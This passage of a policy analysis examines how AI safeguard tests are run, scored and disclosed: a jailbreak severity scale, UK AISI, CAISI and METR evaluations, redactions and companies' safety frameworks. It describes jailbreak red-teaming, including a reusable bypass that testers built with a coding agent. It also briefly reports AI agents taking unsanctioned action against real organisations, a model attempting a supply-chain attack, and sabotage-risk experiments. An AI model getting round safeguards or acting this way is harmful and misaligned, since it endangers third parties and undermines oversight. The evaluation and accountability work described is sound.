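SC Media made a smaller mistake about an attack by Trajectory Labs that exploited a flaw in Firefox. It reported that, according to Anthropic, the attack involved an earlier version of the safeguards. The system card says Trajectory Labs developed the attack on an earlier version and then spent five days adapting it to the launch configuration, so the attack seems to have worked against the launch safeguards as well, at least on Opus 4.8. The journalists had little time to read a system card of more than 300 pages. With a short government report, they could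 have checked the main points in minutes.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that companies and governments needed a common way to rate jailbreaks. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

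Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
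- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Assessors may raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it, so a company can't persuade them to reduce a high score afterwards. The most important rule applies before the scores are added up, and it rates a jailbreak with no capability gain CJS-0 regardless of the other three criteria.

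According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything that the technique got Fable 5 to do, so the capability gain would have been zero and the rating CJS-0. According to the government's account, the technique gave access to Mythos-level capabilities, so the gain would have been large. The other scores could then have been high too, because asking a model to fix the flaws in a codebase takes little skill and other people might well think of it, even if Amazon kept the details confidential.

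So both sides could have applied the scale honestly and reached very different ratings. Using it would still have helped them see that the rating depended on capability gain, which they disagreed about, and that they needed something like the Firefox experiment to measure it.

The draft also leaves open who assigns the scores and what score should lead a government to suspend a model. Without an agreed assessor, companies would score jailbreaks of their own models. The scale does not cover the official's complaint about Anthropic's conduct.

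Another difficulty is that the rating depends on what else is available, as Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could fall to CJS-0 as soon as a competitor releases a stronger model with weak safeguards. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, since blocking one model does little good when another provides the same help, but less sense for a government that wants to keep the capability from spreading. Rating jailbreaks by capability gain is a reasonable principle, but Anthropic had an interest in making it decisive, since it designed the scale after a dispute in which capability gain was its main argument.

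The new vocabulary may already have affected what companies tell the public. Anthropic's September system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means CJS-4 here, the statement would be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks rated "high". The same month, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test the related Mythos 5.1 before release.

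### The seven questions

Anthropic itself reported both government tests of Fable 5, but outsiders know much more about UK AISI's test because Anthropic quoted its findings at length.

| Question | UK AISI's test at launch | CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the testing, and when? | UK AISI, shortly before 9 June. It was still testing on release day. | "Researchers from" CAISI. No dates, but they must have tested the new safeguards between 12 and 30 June. |
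| Which configuration? | The final launch version of the cyber safeguards. | The "prior and new" safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new ones were exactly what went live on 1 July. |
| With what access? | Not stated. | Not stated. |
| How much effort? | A few hours, then about two more days. The number of testers is not public. | Not stated. Any work before launch is part of the "thousands of hours in total". |
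| What did they find? | A jailbreak for single questions and partial success on multi-step tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones. | Only that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". No count of failures and no criterion for success. |
| What changed, and did anyone retest it? | Anthropic planned to keep improving the safeguards. Neither a repair of this jailbreak nor a retest is on the public record. | Anthropic added a classifier after the Amazon report. CAISI tested the new safeguards, but the 99% figure is Anthropic's. |
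| Who reports it? | Anthropic, quoting UK AISI's own text with its caveats. | Anthropic alone. Lutnick's quoted statements don't mention CAISI. |

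## Who decides what is published

Anthropic and CAISI both know how CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5 and what they found, but neither has published the details. Several people usually handle a test result before it becomes public, and each can withhold all or part of it.

### The route from a tester to the public

Suppose a tester at UK AISI finds a universal jailbreak in a model two weeks before its release. The tester had access to the model only because the developer agreed to it, and the terms of that access can specify what the tester must keep confidential and whether the developer may read, correct or veto anything the tester writes.

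The tester first reports the jailbreak privately so that the developer can fix it before anyone else learns of it. If the institute then drafts a public account, the developer may point out errors and ask it to remove trade secrets. Officials may also cut details that would help an attacker or expose what the government knows. The rest can appear on a government website or in the developer's system card, or it can remain unpublished.

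American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's model o1 in late 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December. They published an overview on 18 December, so customers used o1 for 13 days before they could read the results.

A company may review a report only to check for mistakes, or it may have the right to veto publication. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk reports, has worked under both arrangements. It explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that some of its earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. For the 2026 report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could decide which of their non-public information to include,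 but they could not block publication. This kind of control lets a company remove evidence for an unfavourable conclusion, but not the conclusion itself. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small edits after reading their comments.

Sometimes a company publishes an embarrassing fact that does not appear in any government account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Anthropic had introduced models with classifiers to block biological weapons content in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Both institutes were testing Anthropic's classifiers during part of that period. Attacking a classifier shows how well it works when it is on, but testers given a system with the classifier running cannot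 tell that it is off elsewhere.

### What the agreements and the law provide

The institutes announce their agreements with companies, but outsiders can learn little from the announcements about who controls publication. The AI Security Institute lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft from May 2026. Its summary of the Microsoft agreement mentions testing of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, as well as research on society's resilience, but not publication.

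UK AISI publicly reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, so its arrangement with OpenAI evidently allows it to disclose a serious failure in a named product. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI approved the text or only had a chance to correct it.

The American executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This access comes with confidentiality and intellectual property protections and rules on use and nondisclosure. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the law firm mentions no duty to inform the public.

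Officials are to decide which models count as covered frontier models through a classified benchmarking process that measures advanced hacking ability. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* also quotes a clause that rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. A developer could therefore take part, receive an assessment and release its model without the public seeing the threshold or the score. Secrecy is easy to defend for a test of offensive hacking, but the order does little to help customers find out whether a model's safeguards work.

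The order also lets the US government get access first. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places the 30 days before broad release, while both law firms place them before release to trusted partners, which may happen earlier. Foreign evaluators may have to wait until the American review is over.

Anyone can also request records from UK AISI and CAISI under freedom-of-information laws, because both bodies are part of government departments. But the UK and US laws exempt much of what companies hand over, including confidential commercial information and material that bears on national security. Several of these exemptions would probably apply to a request for a full test report on a named model.

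A narrower freedom of information request, asking only for the dates of a test, the hours spent and the version label, is more likely to succeed. In Britain, the exemption for information received in confidence applies to what a public body obtained from someone else. The hours UK AISI's staff worked are the institute's own information, although officials might argue that releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests. Requests like this can't obtain records held only by the companies or by private testers such as METR.

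### Named reports, short posts and anonymous results

Government evaluators have published results in three main forms. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on named models. In 2026 UK AISI published shorter posts on named models, and it has also released results without identifying the models.

The o1 report shows how much a government can disclose. NIST describes the three methods (question sets, tasks that the model carried out with software tools, and probing by scientific experts) and names the four American agencies whose specialists helped. It also reports that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models, so readers can work out that the difference was 18 challenges to 14. NIST adds that o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Readers can see how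 small these numbers are and judge how meaningful the difference is. NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error.

NIST also discloses that the version of o1 the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their own software to compensate, and NIST makes no claims about other versions. An equally short description of the configuration issue in the GPT-5.5 test would have helped outsiders interpret the missing retest.

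The o1 report covers capabilities in hacking, biology and software development but gives no safeguard results. The earlier joint report, published in November 2024 on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did include safeguard results. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* summarises the finding: in most cases, publicly available jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards and got it to answer requests it should have refused. The advocacy group called the combination of dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "terrible". The institute had noted that the result was consistent with earlier research on other systems, so readers had no reason to think Claude's safeguards were unusually weak.

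| Publication | Is the model named? | Main subject | Does it include safeguard results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Capabilities and safeguards | Yes. Public jailbreaks worked in most cases. |
| Joint report on o1, December 2024 | Yes | Capabilities | No |
| UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Hacking capability | No |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Yes | Hacking capability | Yes. Testers found a universal jailbreak in six hours but could not verify the final version. |
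| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | The model's conduct in simulations | No. The cyber classifiers were off. |
| UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | No | Trends across many models | Yes, including the time needed to find jailbreaks |

Most of the publications that name companies contain no safeguard results, while the most detailed comparison of safeguards does not name them. Early in 2026, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations of named models by the institute, compared with 22 anonymised models on which people had made 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or perform illicit tasks. Those attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts. A customer choosing between two products can't use that average, because it doesn't show which models failed most often.

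Companies have an obvious reason to be more comfortable with named results for capabilities than for safeguards. A high hacking score is also good publicity for the model's abilities, while a broken safeguard is bad publicity and may attract attackers. Anonymity makes sense in an industry-wide report such as the Trends Report. But unless UK AISI also publishes safeguard results under the models' names, as it did briefly for GPT-5.5, the public has to get them from the companies.

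### How far the case for secrecy reaches

The best reason to withhold a finding is that it would help people misuse a model. If UK AISI published the text of a working universal jailbreak, anyone could copy it. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually tell the developer first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post on applying that approach to AI safeguards. The approach fits AI imperfectly because close variants of a blocked jailbreak may still work, sometimes on other companies' models. Testers may therefore need to keep an attack secret long after the developer has blocked it.

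This argument doesn't apply to the jailbreaks in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report, because they were already public. The institutes could reveal that most of them worked and still not teach attackers anything new.

Trade secrets are a second reason. To test a safeguard well, an evaluator may need to see how a classifier works or how the company trained its model, and competitors would like to know both. Companies also need to trust the evaluator's security. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds unreleased models or a collection of working jailbreaks is an attractive target, so companies have good reason to insist on strict rules for handling them.

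National security can justify withholding test questions and findings as well as attack methods. UK AISI argued in October 2024 that state evaluators are valuable partly because they can bring security knowledge into their tests. A set of questions about pathogens could then reveal which weapons officials worry about, or how much they know about making them. In the o1 exercise, UK AISI did not publish its findings on biology, while the American institute published some of its own. The Americans reported mainly scores on multiple-choice research questions, and the British may have been testing something more sensitive. NIST disclosed that the British findings were missing, so readers at least know that the published results are incomplete.

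The fourth reason is that companies may tell evaluators less if evaluators publish too freely. Anthropic gave government testers a list of known vulnerabilities in 2025, and it might not do so again if the list became public. A company may also hesitate to admit an unexpected failure to evaluators who are about to write about it.

All four reasons apply to the content of an attack or to confidential information about the system. They are much weaker for basic facts about the test, such as its dates, the hours spent and the version tested, which don't reveal how to attack the model. Learning that experts needed six hours might encourage an attacker, but UK AISI and OpenAI both published that figure for GPT-5.5, apparently judging the risk acceptable. If a flaw is still unfixed, the evaluator can delay publication until the company has fixed it.

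Companies and governments have already published most of these facts at least once, as OpenAI did with its private testers' hours. A company that withholds the same kind of information about another test could have a special reason, but it should be able to explain it in a sentence.

Candid cooperation is the hardest of the four reasons to dismiss, because it applies whether or not a particular fact is dangerous. A company can refuse to take part in future tests just because it dislikes the publicity. An evaluator may therefore agree to publish less in exchange for access, and outsiders will rarely find out what it left out.

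### What a reviewer can say about redactions

A reviewer who has seen hidden evidence can tell readers something about it, as METR has done repeatedly for Anthropic. METR's reviews cover what a model might do on its own or how it might speed up research, not safeguards against misuse, but a government evaluator could review safeguards in the same way.

In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. It found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, goes into more detail. METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and considered

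- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's;
- whether any redaction affected METR's own disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had marked four of the five redacted passages as intellectual property. METR agreed with most of this labeling but found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information instead. Anthropic had attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. These objections were minor, and METR judged that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

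That conclusion is more useful to an outsider than a general assurance that Anthropic had been open. Readers still don't know what the passages contain, but they know that METR read them and reached much the same view as the public evidence would have supported. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and its detailed criticisms make that easier because they suggest that METR examined the passages one by one.

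A reviewer who checks marked redactions can still miss information that the company left out without marking. Anthropic gave METR a lot of information privately, and METR did not systematically assess whether the report should have included it. One item concerned experiments that tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported, which readers know only because METR mentioned it. As a result, METR became slightly less concerned about the model but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report contained errors.

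A reviewer can also agree with a company's conclusion but reject its evidence. METR (2026) did this in May when it reviewed a section on AI systems automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had published only that it agreed with Anthropic, readers would have thought the report much stronger than it was.

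METR has also warned readers when a redaction did matter. In November 2026 it published an investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote that redactions had removed some of the findings "that most informed our conclusions about risk". Thezvi adds that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge how long the acceleration could last. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly without that analysis, but they know that important evidence is missing. The warning also makes METR's earlier reassurances more believable, since METR is evidently free to criticise Anthropic's redactions when it thinks they matter.

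A statement about redactions can be short. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, staff member Lucas Sato listed the redacted material in an online comment. It included details about a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, and was the full list of what had been removed. He said that none of it had affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR states in one sentence at the start of its report on the four companies that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

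But METR decided what counted as important, and it admits that companies removed several interesting details without any note in the text. The opening sentence therefore doesn't mean that the public version is complete. UK AISI and CAISI could publish a similar sentence whenever a company cites their work, and CAISI could publish one about its unpublished tests of Fable 5 without revealing any jailbreaks.

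### Access that others can withdraw

METR is unusually frank about how its need for access affects what it writes. It says in its report on the four companies that it depends on strong working relationships with them, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledges that the relationships played a part, though a careful author might drop a weakly supported claim anyway.

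METR also let each company leave the project silently at any time before the company approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company began and withdrew. A company that expected a bad assessment would have had the most reason to leave, so the published results may give too favourable a picture of the industry. METR accepted this limitation for a first attempt, and says future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure.

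A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is often true, although companies benefit from skilled testing and from being able to cite it. Evaluators depend on companies even when they have funding. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and UK AISI has a secure government budget, but both still need the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

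An evaluator's own mistakes can also interrupt its work. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. Its summaries of these posts don't mention pausing its most dangerous cyber tests in the meantime, which would have been a reasonable precaution. Some testing did continue, since the institute examined GPT-6 Astra around the beginning of September. Outsiders need to know about any pause, or they may mistake a gap in testing for a company's refusal to cooperate or for a clean result.

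Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason for excluding the institute. Its launch post, quoted in Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model and that Anthropic was working with the American government to expand access. The release came shortly after UK AISI's report on the incident involving Mythos 5, but nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic was retaliating.

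Another explanation emerged three weeks later. Politico, citing a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to a Reuters summary carried in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold new models from British testers*. The White House reportedly wanted time to protect American systems before sharing the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned models released on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. METR, a private American organisation, published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 that day. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic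 to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

The request may or may not explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* treats the decision as a sign that Anthropic was complying, and quotes the American official saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which came in the same week as the release of Mythos 5.1. The American review of Astra may have finished earlier, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, cited the Astra test in a letter to a parliamentary committee as evidence that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

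In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express reports that he did not name all the models. Argon is made by Google, but the White House request reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his mention of Argon does not show that either of those companies had resumed sharing. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

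UK AISI had published its test of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so OpenAI was already giving the institute unreleased models. Narayan's statement does not make clear whether Anthropic ever gave the institute Mythos 5.1.

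## Published methods for testing and reporting safeguards

Evaluators and companies mostly decide privately what to publish, one agreement at a time. But since early 2025, government institutes, companies and independent researchers have published general methods that outsiders can compare safeguard claims with. These include rules for testing, such as having skilled people attack the safeguards, and rules for reporting, such as stating how long those people worked. A company can follow one kind of rule without the other, for example by running an excellent test but describing it in one sentence, or by describing a weak test in full.

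Outsiders see only the report of a test, so reporting rules help them more directly than testing methods do. But STREAM, a detailed reporting standard for system cards, covers only capability tests, not safeguard tests. Almost all of the published guidance on testing and reporting is also voluntary.

### UK AISI's five steps

The closest thing to a common method for evaluating safeguards is UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. It summarises a longer paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which came with a template of questions for developers to answer about their own products. The principles draw on UK AISI's tests of several products, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on consultation with developers. UK AISI said it expected to update these resources as the field advanced, but by 23 November 2026 it had listed no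 newer edition among its posts on safeguards.

To illustrate the method, suppose a company says of its new coding assistant, "Our safeguards against ransomware are strong, and UK AISI tested them before release." This example and its figures are invented.

The company starts by writing down what the safeguards must achieve. UK AISI suggests taking a rule from the company's usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, and turning it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. It also recommends stating which attackers the requirement covers and any assumptions about them. Here the company might write that a criminal with ordinary programming skills, who can open five accounts and will spend 100 hours, should have less than a 5% chance of getting working ransomware. This requirement is specific enough that a test could show the safeguards don't meet it,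 whereas "strong" could mean almost anything. UK AISI leaves the choice of requirement to the company, and a company that only requires its safeguards to stop careless beginners will have little trouble producing evidence that they do, so readers should check the requirement first.

Next the company lists its safeguards, which UK AISI sorts into three groups. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, keep people who can use the product from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and account bans, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards, such as a weekly replay of known jailbreaks, make sure that the other two kinds still work months later. UK AISI left protection against theft out of the method, so a completed template does not cover a criminal who steals the model.

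UK AISI accepts several kinds of evidence, including red-teaming of the whole system or of single safeguards, tests on fixed collections of requests, and automated attacks. It considers it important that third parties gather some of the evidence or assess the company's. Suppose the company's safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 stored requests for ransomware, and UK AISI's specialists attacked the launch version for 450 hours, with account bans off, and never got working ransomware. The blocked requests are weak evidence about a determined attacker, who could change a request after the model refuses it. The 450 hours of failed attacks are much better evidence because the specialists could adapt in the same way.

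Before judging whether all this is enough, the company plans how it will retest its safeguards after release. UK AISI puts the plan first because the company has to justify that its safeguards will meet the requirement both at launch and as new jailbreaks appear. The company might promise a new round of red-teaming every three months and after any change to a classifier.

By the formula for failed searches, 450 hours without success are compatible with up to a 49% chance that an equally skilled attacker would succeed in 100 hours (1 − e^(−3 × 100/450)). The requirement was 5%. If the company can show that it bans every account within ten hours of the start of an attack, a criminal with five accounts has only 50 hours, and the upper limit falls to 28%. The company can also reasonably argue that an ordinary programmer would do worse than UK AISI's specialists, but it would need to measure how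 much worse. Without that measurement, it has to extend the search to about 2,900 hours without a success (assuming the 50-hour limit), add another safeguard, or promise less.

The announcement was accurate about UK AISI, and the testers never got past the safeguards. But the company hasn't shown that those safeguards meet its own requirement, and nobody could have worked that out from the announcement alone.

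UK AISI recommends that the company justify its conclusion in writing. It also sees value in letting third parties criticise the justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. These are suggestions, and UK AISI doesn't offer to assess completed templates. A company's claim to have followed the institute's principles therefore doesn't mean it passed a government test, but a reader can fairly ask to see the justification.

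UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, takes the method further with an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An imaginary developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then feeds the estimate into a model of how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. This accounts for how many people try, which the ransomware requirement left out. A 5% chance per criminal may be tolerable if ten people try, but if 10,000 do, about 500 will succeed. However, a company has little data on how many people would try or how soon they would give up.

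### What companies promise about outside testing

The largest developers also have policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that describe how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of these policies and found that in each, the company said it intended to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by third parties or boards. A company can do this without having outsiders try to break its safeguards.

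In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check any score they doubt. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

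Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises but did not measure whether the companies kept them. They caution that even scoring the text involves judgement. A company that tested its safeguards thoroughly but had never promised to would score badly.

The study found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. It recommends that each company pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of how well its safeguards work. For example, a rule might say that if the model completes half of a set of expert hacking tasks, specialists must need at least 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours. Under this hypothetical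 rule, that result would have shown outsiders that the safeguards fell short of the company's own standard, but without such a rule it breaks no commitment.

OpenAI's promise about outside testing leaves it similar discretion. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI commits to having third parties test its safeguards if it judges that a release warrants this and if high-quality testing is available. OpenAI decides whether both conditions hold, so the testing is optional in practice. OpenAI did far more than this required when it gave UK AISI months of access that summer. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes attacks on the safeguards by private testers but none by a government. Because the promise is conditional, that absence does not show that OpenAI broke it.

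AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 version for not discussing how good the evidence for a safeguard has to be. The passage is mainly about models that might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but the same question arises for misuse. Under UK AISI's method, companies are meant to answer it at the start.

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) that independent assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. This statement doesn't commit OpenAI to an outside test of any particular model.

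Anthropic committed in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to seek input from outside experts while developing its safeguard assessments, and said it might also do so before final decisions, but experts can give input without testing anything. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a version built around regular risk reports. METR has shown through its reviews that outsiders can closely examine the reasoning in such a report, but reading a report doesn't test how well a classifier withstands attacks.

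Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on evaluating mitigations, which include safeguards. Google's approach resembles UK AISI's example. The company prepares a safety case, and a governance body inside Google must find it adequate before general release. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also refers readers to the technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate".

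Meta says in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* that it will set out how it will "confirm internally and demonstrate externally" that its safeguards are sufficient. This wording is stronger and closer to what an outsider needs, but Meta could try to demonstrate sufficiency by publishing its own results, without involving an outside tester.

All of these companies can rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification. They also found that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from sensible adaptation if there is no change log. Anyone checking a claim against a framework should therefore use the version in force when the company released the model.

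### Standards for reporting a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for judging how clearly a system card reports tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A card gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing otherwise. The lead authors built on an earlier checklist, asked specialists in transparency and in chemical and biological risks to review the draft, and test-scored several existing cards to make sure the criteria were clear.

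Anyone can apply STREAM using only the published card. A high score means that the company reported a test clearly, even if the test went badly. A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three companies' cards from spring 2025 with the standard. The companies wrote those cards before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows their reporting habits, not whether they complied.

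STREAM doesn't cover safeguard tests, but an outsider can apply its grading scale to the seven questions. On UK AISI's test of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic earns three points for publishing the tester and rough date, the configuration and the findings. It earns half a point each for partial information about effort and for using UK AISI's own text, and nothing for access or repairs, for a total of 4 out of 7. CAISI's tests of the same product total 1.5, with half points for the tester, the configuration and the retest of the new safeguards. Someone else might grade a little differently, but UK AISI's result, the less flattering of the two, would still be the better documented.

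The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, applies to the evaluators themselves. Transluce's launch event announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. Speakers at the event came from organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. They included a former acting director of CAISI but no current official of a government institute.

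SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard when assessing models' biological capabilities and safeguards. It tests versions as close as possible to the public product, safeguards included, and also asks for versions without safety filters. It discloses which configurations it had and for how long, who paid for the work, and whether it had too little access to judge something properly. Developers see the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide poor performance or other unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

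SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's, where it considers disclosure appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. If CAISI had done this for Fable 5, the public could have read CAISI's opinion of the safeguards in its own words. SecureBio still decides which results are suitable for publication, and a developer that dislikes these terms can hire someone else. In describing its practices, SecureBio doesn't mention checking a developer's repairs or say that anyone checks whether it follows AEF-1.

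OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) proposes what evaluators should disclose about tests of products like OpenAI's own, which is unusual for a company to do. For a safeguard test, OpenAI recommends reporting which safeguards were on, how the testers attacked, what software they used and how much effort they were allowed. It also argues that the effort should match that of the attacker in question. Too little effort makes safeguards look stronger than they are, and too much can exaggerate the danger.

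OpenAI uses UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 as an example and adds detail about how the testers developed the six-hour jailbreak. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build custom software around the model. The software inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation, kept it in place across turns and after blocks, and applied it to all the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. The six hours therefore produced a reusable tool, and each further request presumably took the testers little extra work, which a report giving only the hours would have left out.

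But OpenAI doesn't mention in the playbook that UK AISI never got to verify the repaired safeguards, and its list of facts to report omits repairs, retests and the date of the test. OpenAI makes everything on the list subject to security and confidentiality concerns, which is reasonable but leaves open who decides whether a concern is serious enough to withhold a fact.

In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it has put the playbook's principles into practice through its partnerships with CAISI and UK AISI. It mentions the work on biological misuse, which it had described in September 2025 without saying how many hours UK AISI spent or how many attempts it made. The playbook asks for that information, so OpenAI's statement describes the testing more accurately than the public report.

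*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. Readers should be able to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible. Repeating a safeguard test exactly would often require the secret jailbreaks used in it, so only trusted evaluators could attempt it. Anthropic's draft severity scale, by contrast, rates jailbreaks that someone has already found.

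### Guidance from industry and government

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers, has published a report on its members' practices for outside assessments of capabilities and safeguards (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The report gives three reasons to bring in a third party. An outsider can confirm a company's result, test the same claim by an independent method, or supply expertise that the company lacks.

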